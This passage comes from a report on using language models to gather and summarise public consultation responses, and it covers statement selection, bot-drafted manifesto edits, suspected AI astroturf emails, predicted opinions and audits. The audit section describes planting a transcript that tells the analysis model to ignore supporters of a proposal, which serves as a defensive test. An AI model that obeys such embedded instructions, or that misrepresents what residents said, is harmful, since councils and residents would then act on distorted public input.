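| Participants' questions chosen by an optimising program | 12 of 12 |

The average LLM set scored better than the moderator's choice on 10 of the 12 panels. The moderator's worst score was 2.23, on a panel with 293 participants and 11 questions. About 60 of those participants would have preferred the same omitted question, although 27 were enough to justify including it.

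The LLM had no clear advantage over the participants' own questions. The optimising program, which selects from those questions, beat the best LLM set on six panels, tied on three and lost on three. Its wins included all four of the larger panels. The program may be too slow to use during a large event, but it keeps people's own words, which could make the selection easier to trust.

De and colleagues couldn't check their similarity scores with the participants. The audit also doesn't account for good reasons to leave a question out, such as an expert having already answered it. Like Mahajan's coverage score, it could score opposing opinions as similar. A council could still use the audit to compare drafts of a report if it asked a sample of residents to rate the statements.

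### Common ground or disagreement

People who want officials to see common ground argue that officials already see plenty of conflict in public debate. "Why do we instantly jump to trying to find something we disagree on," Ford asked in the interview with StateScoop. If a council learns that all 100 residents want the pavement repaired, it can repair it without either side losing. A shared proposal may also give opponents a starting point for harder questions.

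The other side replies that governments are needed most where people disagree. The council could have guessed that residents like smooth pavements. It has to decide how to use one strip of road, and the upkeep report doesn't mention that choice. Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics lacks compromise proposals, and think that whether people accept one depends mainly on their competing interests. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that even Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

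There is little direct evidence on which kind of report works better. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people from a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by one from Polis. That result is about how participants felt, so officials might still find the Polis summary more useful.

Polis is meant both to show participants where they stand in relation to others and to find points of rough consensus, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*. vTaiwan, the Taiwanese consultation project, used Polis to discuss AI regulation and reported five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how the organisers then built a discussion around the most divisive statements and had participants vote on those statements before and after the discussion.

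The better choice depends on the decision. Bowling Green asked an open question about the next 25 years, so a list of shared priorities was a reasonable place to start. A similar list for the shopping street would leave out the one thing the council had to decide.

| Rule | What it tells an official | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Most often mentioned | Which points the most people raised | A large minority that wants something else |
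| Polis's consensus score | Which statements every group accepts | How much people care, and what divides them |
| Habermas Machine | A wording that many members will accept | Whether they would accept the same decision |
| Proportional selection | The main positions and their rough sizes | Where the groups agree, and positions held by few people |

A proportional report can leave out quite large groups. If it has five statements for 100 residents, a group needs 20 people to be guaranteed one, so 19 people who need step-free access to the shops could go unmentioned. Doubling the number of statements would lower the threshold to 10 people, but a hazard that only three residents know about would still need a separate search.

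The organiser should choose the rule before reading the replies. Otherwise, a council that already favours parking can rank opinions by frequency, and one that wants to avoid the argument can report the opinions about the pavement, both without misquoting anyone. The organiser should also publish how each group voted on each statement, which takes only three rows for this street.

| Statement | Agree, of the 60 | Agree, of the 40 |
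|---|---|---|
| Repair the pavement | 60 | 40 |
| More parking | 60 | 0 |
| A bus lane | 0 | 40 |

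## Agents that write or answer in a resident's name

Every rule for combining opinions assumes that the opinions came from residents. But software can write a resident's message, send it, or predict what the resident would have said. An official who sees only the result may not know how much of it the resident contributed.

### Drafts that a resident asked for

During his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo, Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared files, and invited the public to suggest edits. He accepted 87, some of them technical updates. One user proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and the change was in the manifesto a day later.

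Few voters know how to use GitHub, so the team built Idobata, a bot that talks with people about what they want changed and files the proposal for them. Schneier and Sanders report that the first version of Team Mirai's manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them from the bot. The party accepted 348 suggestions, 190 of them from the bot.

| How the suggestion arrived | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
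|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bot | about 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Some other way | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |

Because the published figures are rounded, the second rate could be as low as 65 per cent, but the gap would still be very large. The gap doesn't show that the bot writes bad drafts, because people who can use GitHub may submit proposals that are closer to finished, and some of their changes may be small corrections that nobody would refuse. A bot that makes suggesting easy will also attract more vague and repeated ideas.

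Anno's acceptance of a draft also doesn't show that it was faithful to the conversation behind it, because he decides only whether he agrees with the proposal. Suppose a cleaner asks the bot for a later bus because the last one leaves before her shift ends, and the bot proposes subsidised taxis for night workers. Anno might like the idea, and the cleaner might be glad of it, even though it isn't what she asked for.

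Letting people read the draft before the bot files it would catch some of these mistakes, but not all, because people often approve inaccurate paraphrases. A harder test is to show the cleaner her own draft alongside three that the bot wrote for other people on the same subject, with "none of these" as a fifth option, and ask which one matches her proposal. Someone guessing at random would pick the right draft a fifth of the time. If nearly everyone picks their own, the drafts at least preserve the differences between people's proposals.

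People could still recognise a draft even if the bot had added something to it. A member of staff can find additions by reading the conversation and writing down what the person asked for before opening the draft. At ten minutes each, checking all 190 accepted drafts would take about 32 hours, a modest amount of work for a party's manifesto. The party would also need to check a random sample of the rejected drafts, in case a good idea was rejected because the bot described it badly.

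The form letters that campaign groups have long asked supporters to sign can also distort preferences, because a supporter who wants something slightly different usually has to sign the standard text or stay silent. A bot can record the difference, but officials, who can recognise a form letter at once, may mistake a bot's draft for a letter the resident wrote alone.

### The Southern California emails

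The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against two rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. They came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't tell the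 newspaper who had paid for the emails.

Staff became suspicious for several reasons. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address alone doesn't prove forgery, because a company could use one address to send letters that many people had approved.

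The agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Five replied. Two said they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he told Takemura that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4 per cent of those contacted responded, a believable rate for people who had supported campaigns before. The agency never definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

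Whether the named person agreed to send a letter matters more than whether AI wrote it. If a resident reads and approves an AI's letter, it expresses an opinion the resident holds. A letter that a consultant signs with a stranger's name is false, even if the consultant typed it by hand.

It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which normally receives fewer than ten comments on an item. Klink said they had made a "massive difference", but as a consultant he has a commercial reason to say so. By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The region's federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and about 250 people attended the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The rules would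 have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so even a small influence could have decided the outcome. But none of this shows that any member changed sides because of the emails.

Twenty-two elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules. Takemura reported the same month that no formal investigation had begun.

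In the Bay Area case, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails bearing their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, but the council didn't answer questions about what the money was for. The regulator's staff have since recommended delaying the rule by a year.

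### What five replies can show

Three denials out of five suggests that 60 per cent of the Southern California emails were unauthorised, but five replies are far too few to support that figure. Suppose the true share of people who would deny sending an email is p, and the five who replied were a random selection. The chance that at least three of them deny it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p were 14.7 per cent, the chance of three or more denials would be 2.5 per cent. If p were 94.7 per cent, the chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 15 to 95 per cent.

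It is normal for some people to deny making comments filed in their name, even when nobody has raised concerns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. GAO wrote to more than 10,000 of them, according to regreport.info's *Did you say that?* (2019). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports that, depending on the agency, 5 to 30 per cent of people said they hadn't made the comment and 48 to 87 per cent confirmed that they had. Each estimate has a margin of error of 9 percentage points or less.

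Three or more denials in five replies would occur about 16 per cent of the time if the California emails were like the comments at the agency with the most denials, but only about 1 time in 900 if they were like those at the agency with the fewest. The emails are therefore unlikely to have been as reliable as the best federal comments, but five replies can't show that they were worse than the least reliable ones.

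This calculation ignores the 167 people who didn't reply. Someone whose name was used without permission may be angry enough to reply, while a genuine sender may mistake the agency's email for a scam. If people who hadn't agreed were five times as likely to reply as genuine senders, the three denials and two confirmations would imply that only 23 per cent of the emails were unauthorised. But an invented or abandoned address never produces a reply. If unauthorised emails were only a third as likely to get a reply as genuine ones, the share would be 82 per cent. Without any assumption about the missing replies, between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails could be unauthorised.

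The agency would get a better estimate by choosing 100 people at random and pursuing each one by phone, by letter and on the doorstep than by only sending more emails. To estimate the share within 10 percentage points by email, it would need about 96 replies, which means writing to about 3,300 people at the same response rate, and it still wouldn't know the views of the 97 per cent who didn't reply.

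Supporters of the air rules have built a website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can search the published emails for their names. The site could uncover many forgeries, but it can't show how common they are, because people who find a letter they did send have little reason to report it.

### Fake comments before language models

People have organised fake public comments on a large scale without LLMs. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

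| Source of fake comments | Number | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | more than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified source | more than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment. It hired marketing companies that copied names and addresses they already held and falsely said the people listed had agreed to take part. One company used personal details from a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

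The number of comments can influence a decision even when the law gives it no weight. The FCC chairman's office said that commenting "is not an opinion poll", according to Radio World, and GAO points out that agencies must consider what a comment says rather than who sent it. Yet the industry's internal documents show that its campaign was meant to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

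Asking supposed commenters whether they sent a comment detects stolen identities much better than invented ones. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017) describes a survey in which researchers emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88 per cent of people listed as supporting repeal said they hadn't sent the comment, compared with 4 per cent of people listed as opposing it. The survey missed many fakes against repeal because they used invented addresses, so the researchers' emails bounced. The attorney general later counted more than nine million fake comments on that side.

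The crude fakes of 2017 were also easy to spot because they were repetitive. Radio World reports that about a third of all comments consisted of the same sentence in favour of net neutrality. Those 7.57 million comments carried only about 50,500 different combinations of name and address. An LLM could give each comment its own wording and complaint about the cost of broadband. Software that looks for duplicates would then find nothing, and a tool that sorts comments into themes would count every one.

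LLMs also remove the effort that used to show a person cared. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, asked in Planning Magazine how he can "know what really matters to the public anymore" when commenting takes no effort. In February 2026, he introduced a bill that would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback. If lawmakers define such feedback too broadly, officials could also discard a letter that a resident with poor written English asked a bot to draft and then approved.

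Checking identity avoids that problem, and the Southern California agency is considering it. In the 2017 consultation, only 3 per cent of comments had definitely gone through email validation, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited by Radio World. But each extra check may put off genuine residents, especially if they worry about what the agency will do with their data. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, suggests small checks such as asking for a postcode, though a marketing company that already holds a list of names and addresses could easily pass that one.

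A confirmation message to the named person is a better check on consent. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and discovered that the people named hadn't sent them. An agency could automate this check by sending each named person the full text and counting the comment only after they approve it. The agency would need contact details from a source other than the campaign, because the campaign could supply addresses that it controls.

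### Predicting what a resident would say

A predicted opinion goes further than a draft, because the resident says nothing about the proposal at all. The organiser gives a model some information about a person, then the question and the possible answers, and asks which answer that person would choose. The information usually takes one of these forms:

- demographics, such as "a woman of 67 who rents a flat in the north of the town"
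- past answers, such as how she responded to earlier surveys
- a transcript of an interview about her life and views.

A simulated respondent is a model that answers as a person would, and a digital twin is one that imitates a particular person. An AI delegate is a digital twin whose answers count in a decision. Lazar and Manuali describe work by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues (2024), who trained LLMs on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, aiming to let the models stand in for those people. Jarrett and colleagues (2025) also built models to represent individuals in group decisions.

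The Habermas Machine also relies on predictions, but group members rank its final four statements themselves. This ranking protects participants from a bad prediction, but not people who never took part.

Predicting opinions is hard even with good information. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models read a person's own opinion before predicting how that person would rate a summary. The best general-purpose LLM's predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the actual ratings, which means they accounted for 4 per cent of the variation. The specially trained model's correlation was 0.48, or 23 per cent of the variation. Rating a summary is a different task from supporting or opposing a bus lane, and a model may do better on questions that follow party lines. But a council has no written opinion to give the model for someone who didn't reply.

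### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Developers often report how many answers a model predicts correctly. Suppose 70 of 100 residents want more parking and 30 want a bus lane, and the model has no information that distinguishes them. If it predicts the more common answer for each person, it will be right 70 per cent of the time, but its predictions will show all 100 residents wanting parking.

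The model could instead pick answers at random, choosing parking 70 per cent of the time. Its total would then be about right, but its answers would match those of individual residents only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

| Method | Individual answers correct | Reported support for parking | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Random answers in the right proportions | 58% | about 70% | 70% |

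The method with the higher accuracy score gives the council a worse picture of the town because it removes the variety from people's answers. To show that a model is useful, a developer should therefore publish the model's totals and the spread of its answers alongside its accuracy for individuals, and compare that accuracy with the 70 per cent anyone could get by always guessing the majority answer.

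People's own inconsistency also limits how well a model can match their answers. If residents give the same answer only 80 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later, a model that matches 64 per cent of their answers has done 80 per cent as well as they did. This is a reasonable way to judge the model, but calling it "80 per cent accurate" would hide that it got more than a third of the answers wrong.

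Averages can also hide large errors for small groups. If a model correctly predicts 84 per cent of answers from nine-tenths of a town's residents and 44 per cent from the rest, its overall accuracy is 80 per cent. Suppose it also overstates the smaller group's support for a plan by 30 points. The town-wide total moves by only 3 points, so a council checking it against a poll would probably not notice the error. If the smaller group consists of recent immigrants who rarely answer consultations, the model would be least accurate for the people it was supposed to include.

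### Filling in for people who never reply

The argument for predicted opinions is that officials already guess what silent residents think, usually without writing the guess down or testing it. A model's guess takes little effort to produce, and anyone can compare it with real answers. Predictions could also cover residents who have no time to reply or don't speak the council's language.

A model that learns from people who replied can reproduce the bias in who chose to reply. In the evenly divided city where supporters of a plan were three times as likely as opponents to reply, a model trained on the replies would predict 75 per cent support among the people who didn't. An LLM also draws on other text from its training, which might make its estimate more accurate, but the council can't tell from the replies whether it has.

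To find out, the council needs real answers from a random sample. It can then use them to correct the predictions:

corrected share = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of the city supports the plan. In a random sample of 400 people, it predicts 59 per cent support, but 48 per cent actually support it. The corrected share is 60 + (48 − 59), or 49 per cent.

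The predictions then add precision to the sample instead of replacing it, by an amount that depends on their correlation, r, with the real answers. If the council scales the predictions in the best way, its 400 interviews give the precision of 400 / (1 − r²) interviews. That is about 520 interviews when the correlation is 0.48, and about 417 when it is 0.20. A council might well want the equivalent of 120 extra interviews for almost no money, but it still has to carry out the first 400, and the calculation assumes that everyone in the sample replies.

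No correction can supply facts that only residents know. If a cycle route floods and nobody has written about it, a simulated resident's answer about it will only be a guess. A model can produce a believable complaint about flooding for any street, so officials might send an engineer to a street that doesn't flood. Simulated residents are safer for testing a questionnaire before it opens, since the organiser can discard their answers.

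### Why a prediction is not participation

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of a resident's views would leave out her participation, which matters to many supporters of democracy. A woman who writes to her councillor chooses to speak, decides what to emphasise and can complain if nobody answers. When a model predicts her letter, she does none of this and may not know that it happened. Participation is probably the kind of activity that Lazar and Manuali don't want to automate, and their objection to LLMs in formal decisions rules out delegates that vote.

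Opinion polls also estimate the views of people who never took part, and few people think polls take away anyone's say. Defenders can fairly make this comparison as long as the council publishes the prediction as an estimate for a group. The comparison fails if the council adds 5,000 simulated replies to 500 real ones and announces that 5,500 residents responded. The 5,000 who never replied would be in much the same position as the people in California who said they had never heard of the emails sent under their names.

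Some residents choose not to reply because they trust their neighbours to decide, or because they think the consultation is a sham. A model that fills in their answers turns their silence into support or opposition, and the council loses a warning that people have stopped believing in the process. The council also has less reason to translate the form or knock on doors if software supplies answers for residents who didn't reply.

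Consent removes part of the objection. A resident could appoint a delegate, tell it what she cares about and let it answer the many small consultations she has no time to read. But a delegate that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. She would need to see each answer before it counts and be able to change it. Once she has approved it, the answer is much like a draft from the Idobata bot. The council should record whether she reviewed it, because an answer she has never seen is still a prediction, even though she agreed to the arrangement.

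## How to check that officials received what residents said

An audit needs several checks, because each one covers only part of the route from resident to official. Suppose a city council has an agent interview 10,000 residents about closing the high street to cars. The agent asks everyone the same opening question, whether they support the closure, and then asks for their reasons. A model sorts the transcripts into 15 themes and writes a two-page report for councillors, which includes these claims:

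- 62 per cent of participants support the closure and 30 per cent oppose it.
- 12 per cent are worried about disabled parking.
- Most opponents would accept the closure if shops could still receive deliveries in the morning.

Before the vote, the council asks an auditor with no stake in the plan or the software to check the report.

### Records and quotes

The auditor can check only what the council has kept, so the council should keep every transcript, the agent's system prompt, the name and version of each model, and each draft of the theme list. It also needs to keep abandoned interviews and any text the software skipped, or the auditor can't tell whose views never reached the model.

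In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues kept records like these for a real consultation. Between July and October 2025, the European Commission invited comments on its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law covering issues such as addictive design and misleading influencer marketing. The researchers had a model list the topics in each passage and support every topic with at least one exact quote from the text. The model produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotes from 4,322 submissions. In an online dashboard, readers can go from any topic to the quote, the paragraph and the full submission.

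Software then compared the quotes with the original text, and 99.1 per cent matched exactly or closely. The model may have invented the remaining 190 or so. A council can run this check on every quote at almost no cost.

The check can't detect when the model files a genuine quote under the wrong topic, and Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet evaluated the quality of the topics. The check also can't detect omissions. The model found no topic in 33.6 per cent of the passages it received. That is correct for a signature or a heading, but someone would have to read a sample of those passages to find out whether the model also missed opinions. The software screened out other passages before they reached the model and recorded why. The researchers warn that this screening works poorly on tables and short policy recommendations, so someone needs to read a sample of the rejected text too.

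Merging topics can also change the counts. For concerns outside the Commission's seven planned categories, the model created 1,458 labels, which the researchers reduced to 224. Three of the original labels were "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Keeping them separate would have made one concern look like three smaller ones. The dashboard shows the labels before and after merging, so readers can check the researchers' choices.

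The high-street report claims that most opponents would accept the closure if morning deliveries were allowed, and it links this claim to 40 quotes. The quotes are all genuine, and each is from an opponent who would accept the closure on that condition. But 3,000 participants oppose the closure, so the quotes support only "some opponents". Software that only matches quotes would miss the error, which the auditor catches by comparing the claim's wording with the number of people behind it.

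### Asking the participants

At the end of each interview, the agent shows the participant its record of their position and reasons, and asks what it got wrong or left out. Of 10,000 participants, 500 correct something. The number of wrong records may be higher, because people often approve inaccurate paraphrases. If participants approve 80 per cent of wrong records and 98 per cent of accurate ones, then about 1,670 records were wrong, and about 1,330 of them still are.

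An auditor learns more from comparing groups' correction rates than from the total number of corrections. If 8 per cent of a proposal's opponents correct their record but only 3 per cent of its supporters do, the agent may be recording opponents less accurately. Opponents may instead be more willing to complain, so the auditor should read some corrections from each side.

Participants can also check the analysis together. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that people use to record small-group conversations on their phones. It transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge the AI's interpretation. The company says Dembrane has been used for almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years. Someone who sees the whole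 room's themes can notice that a subject is missing, which they couldn't do from their own record alone. But one confident speaker could settle the interpretation for everyone, so an organiser should collect written corrections from each person before the group discusses them. The organiser should also publish how many people asked for changes and how many changes it made.

An accurate record of an interview may still have no effect on the final report. The council therefore sends the two-page draft report to 500 randomly chosen participants, each with their own record, and asks which part of the report covers their main point. Fifteen per cent of those who reply answer "none". This is not necessarily a fault, because a report that short can't include everything. But many of these people had talked about disabled parking, so the auditor has a reason to check that theme closely. A low coverage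 score for the same people would be another reason. Participants in Team Mirai's interviews can do a version of this check unprompted, using the published sessions and the citations in the findings, but few are likely to.

Residents' confirmation of a record doesn't show whether the agent influenced them, so the council also needs to compare their answers from before and after the interview. Someone using a false identity can also confirm a false record, so the council has to verify separately that participants are real residents. The air quality agency in Southern California considered doing this after its disputed emails.

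### Reading a random sample

Reading transcripts chosen at random is the best way to find out what the model missed. The chance that a sample contains at least one person with a given view is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of participants who hold the view and n is the number of transcripts in the sample. If 1 per cent of participants hold a view, staff would need to read 299 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one participant who holds it. If 5 per cent hold it, 59 are enough. If only ten of the 10,000 participants hold it, staff would need to read about 2,600.

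The auditor also has to notice the view when reading. An auditor who overlooks half of all mentions would need 598 transcripts instead of 299. The 95 per cent chance applies to a single view. If 15 different views are each held by 1 per cent of participants, a sample of 299 has about a 46 per cent chance of including all of them (0.95¹⁵), and the auditor would need about 565 transcripts to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

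The Department for Transport faced this problem when it decided how many replies staff should read to check CAT's themes. Its analysts simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of replies and themes. For each one, they drew a random sample of replies and recorded whether it contained at least 95 per cent of the themes. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a sample meeting that threshold from the features of a consultation, and turned the model into a calculator.

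The department's example of reading 120 replies out of 5,000 assumes that there are 15 themes, that each appears in at least 5 per cent of replies, and that no reply contains more than five themes. If the themes appear independently, the formula above gives a similar answer of 111 replies for a 95 per cent chance of including all 15.

Staff treat the calculator's number as a starting point. If they find themes that CAT missed, they keep reading until further replies add no new ones. The method is slightly more lenient for long lists of themes, because a sample that misses one theme out of 20 still contains 95 per cent and counts as a success. The department acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the 5 per cent assumption. If 15 themes each appeared in 1 per cent of replies, a sample of 120 replies would almost certainly miss some.

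The auditor also wants to know whether the report's percentages are right, which takes a different calculation:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 transcripts, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points. They also have a 98 per cent chance of including a view that 1 per cent of participants hold, so one sample can serve both purposes. Staff code these transcripts blind, and a second person codes 100 of them to show how often coders disagree. The auditor can use the results to calculate F1 scores as well as percentages.

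In the high-street audit, the coders find that 80 of the 400 people, or 20 per cent, are worried about disabled parking. Even with a margin of error of 4 points either way, this is well above the report's 12 per cent. It implies that about 2,000 people have this worry, rather than the 1,200 implied by the report.

A sample of 400 contains few people from small groups. If 300 of the 10,000 interviews were in Bengali, the sample would include about 12 of them. The auditor therefore draws another 100 Bengali transcripts, which is enough to estimate a percentage for that group to within about ten percentage points.

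This work is still needed after a successful pilot. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, found that spot checks of the Home Office's AI summaries of asylum cases showed higher error rates than the pilot had. Experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. At that rate, the council would read 30 of its 10,000 transcripts and have a 26 per cent chance of seeing a view held by 1 per cent of participants.

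### Rerunning the analysis

The auditor then reruns the software on the same transcripts, changing one thing at a time. Shuffling the transcripts shows how much the report depends on their order and on chance. If disabled parking is among the five largest themes in only four of five shuffled runs, councillors should treat its rank as uncertain. The Department for Transport averaged its blind tests of theme generation over five runs to account for this kind of variation.

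Repeating the analysis with a different model shows whether the findings depend on one supplier's product. The department found that even minor changes to a prompt affected results, and it had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it upgraded the model. If a supplier replaces the model halfway through a consultation, the council should reanalyse all the transcripts with a single version. The dashboard by Bertaglia and colleagues lets readers switch between runs and see each run's settings.

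Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a finding is right, because different models can share a blind spot, as Zhu and colleagues found with unusual opinions.

An auditor can test for omissions by planting views in the data, because the auditor then knows what the software should find. DSIT reports that Consult's developers tested it on replies from invented people, written to contain known themes. The auditor can do the same with a copy of the data from a real consultation. For the high street, the auditor writes 20 unusual but plausible concerns and adds each one to ten transcripts. After a full run, 14 of the 20 appear in the theme list and three in the report. This suggests that a concern raised by ten people has about a 70 per cent chance of reaching the list, although with only 20 tests the true figure could be from 46 to 88 per cent. Repeating the test with three, 30 and 100 transcripts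 per concern would show how many people need to raise a concern before the software finds it.

A person should write the planted concerns in the style of real participants. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which 20 models found between 46 and 80 per cent of the themes that people had identified. The models did much better on text written by an LLM, so using an LLM to write the planted concerns would make the software look more reliable than it is.

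The auditor can also plant an attack, such as a transcript that instructs the model to ignore everyone who supports the closure. If the totals change by more than one transcript should change them, anyone could manipulate the consultation. The department was still testing CAT against malicious replies like this when it published its evaluation.

### Comparing participants with the city

To learn whether the participants resemble other residents, which the checks so far don't show, the council needs to ask a random sample of residents the same opening question. Of 1,000 residents who answer, 51 per cent support the closure, compared with 62 per cent of the people the agent interviewed. The survey's margin of error is about three points, so chance can't explain the gap. The participants were probably unrepresentative, although people who declined the survey may also differ from those who answered.

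The auditor should compare the survey with participants' own answers, not with the report, because a mistake in the report could hide a gap between the survey and those answers. The survey also needs to use the same random split of question wordings as the interviews. If both used one slanted question, they could produce the same misleading figure.

Comparing reasons is harder, because a survey that lists all 15 themes will get more mentions of each one than the agent's open questions did. The auditor can compare how the themes rank but not their percentages. To check whether its report includes a statement for every large group, the council can ask the survey's respondents to rate the report's statements, then apply the justified representation test to the ratings.

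### Whether councillors took in the report

A corrected report has no effect if nobody reads it. Before the vote, the council's clerk could ask each councillor to write down the main objections from memory. If most of them mention traffic and nobody mentions disabled parking, they probably didn't discuss the parking objection, even though it was sent to them. Councillors may dislike being tested, so the clerk could instead require them to respond in writing to each main objection before the vote. This wouldn't prove that anyone had thought hard about the objections, but residents could see which ones went unanswered.

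### Cost and privacy

Most of the cost is staff time. The Department for Transport's reviewers took an average of 160 minutes to check themes against 100 written replies. Interview transcripts are much longer, so the estimates below allow 15 minutes per transcript.

| Task | Amount | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report's claims with their quotes | 40 claims | 20 hours |
| Code the random sample | 400 transcripts | 100 hours |
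| Code part of the sample a second time | 100 transcripts | 25 hours |
| Code the extra Bengali transcripts | 100 transcripts | 25 hours |
| Write planted views and compare reruns | 20 views | 30 hours |

At £40 an hour, these 200 hours would cost £8,000. The department assumes that a medium-sized consultation, with about 15,000 replies, costs £80,000 to £100,000, and estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of that. The audit would therefore cost at most a fifth of the saving. These are rough figures for written replies, and they don't include the random-sample survey, which could cost more than the rest of the audit.

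Reruns are cheap by comparison. Consult cost £240 for the Independent Water Commission's 50,000 responses, so ten reruns at that price would cost £2,400, though rerunning it on 10,000 long interviews could cost more.

Publishing every transcript would let anyone repeat the audit, but it could expose participants. Removing names may not be enough, because a neighbour could easily recognise a woman who mentions her wheelchair, her street and her weekly hospital appointment.

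*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes recording what each person has consented to, who may see their contribution, how long the organiser may keep it and whether anyone may reuse it. No one has yet evaluated the full system in use. A council could apply the idea by asking participants for separate permission to publish their transcript, quote from it or show it to an auditor. People who agree to publication may differ from those who refuse, so the published transcripts wouldn't be a reliable sample. The auditor therefore needs confidential access to every transcript, while the public can see the prompts, counts, audit results and any quotes participants have approved.

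### The legal duty to consider responses

An audit matters more if someone has to act on its findings. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments using AI to listen should let people challenge how the AI represents them, and should connect what they hear to decisions. The law requires some of this.

In the UK, courts judge whether a consultation was fair using the Gunning principles, which require officials to take responses into account conscientiously. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that officials fail this test if they rely on an AI summary that omitted or misrepresented what people said. The institute, which sells training on consultations, also notes that public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality. Undercounting concerns about disabled parking could therefore create a legal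 problem.

Courts have been less strict than the institute's argument suggests. In 2025 the High Court ruled on Lambeth council's plan to restrict traffic in West Dulwich, in south London. According to Local Government Lawyer, residents complained that officers all left a public event for lunch at the same time, and that the online form let people comment only on how to carry out the plan, not on whether to carry it out. The court agreed that the council could have run parts of the consultation better, but did not find the process unfair enough to be unlawful.

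The council lost on a different point. A residents' group had given it a 53-page presentation that included new accident data. Officers passed the document around, but it never reached the people who wrote the report behind the decision, and the report didn't mention it. The court found that ignoring such relevant material was unlawful.

The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that losing one detailed submission with new evidence may carry more legal risk than miscounting a common theme by several percentage points. The auditor's random sample is unlikely to catch such a loss, because it has only a 4 per cent chance of including any particular transcript. Staff also need a list of every response that contains specific evidence, with an answer to each. Software can help draw up this list. CAT, for example, has an optional step that flags replies with features such as concrete proposals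 or technical expertise.

In the United States, federal agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A comment's significance depends on what it contains, not on how many people sent it. An agency that used AI only to find common themes could therefore miss a comment it was legally required to answer.

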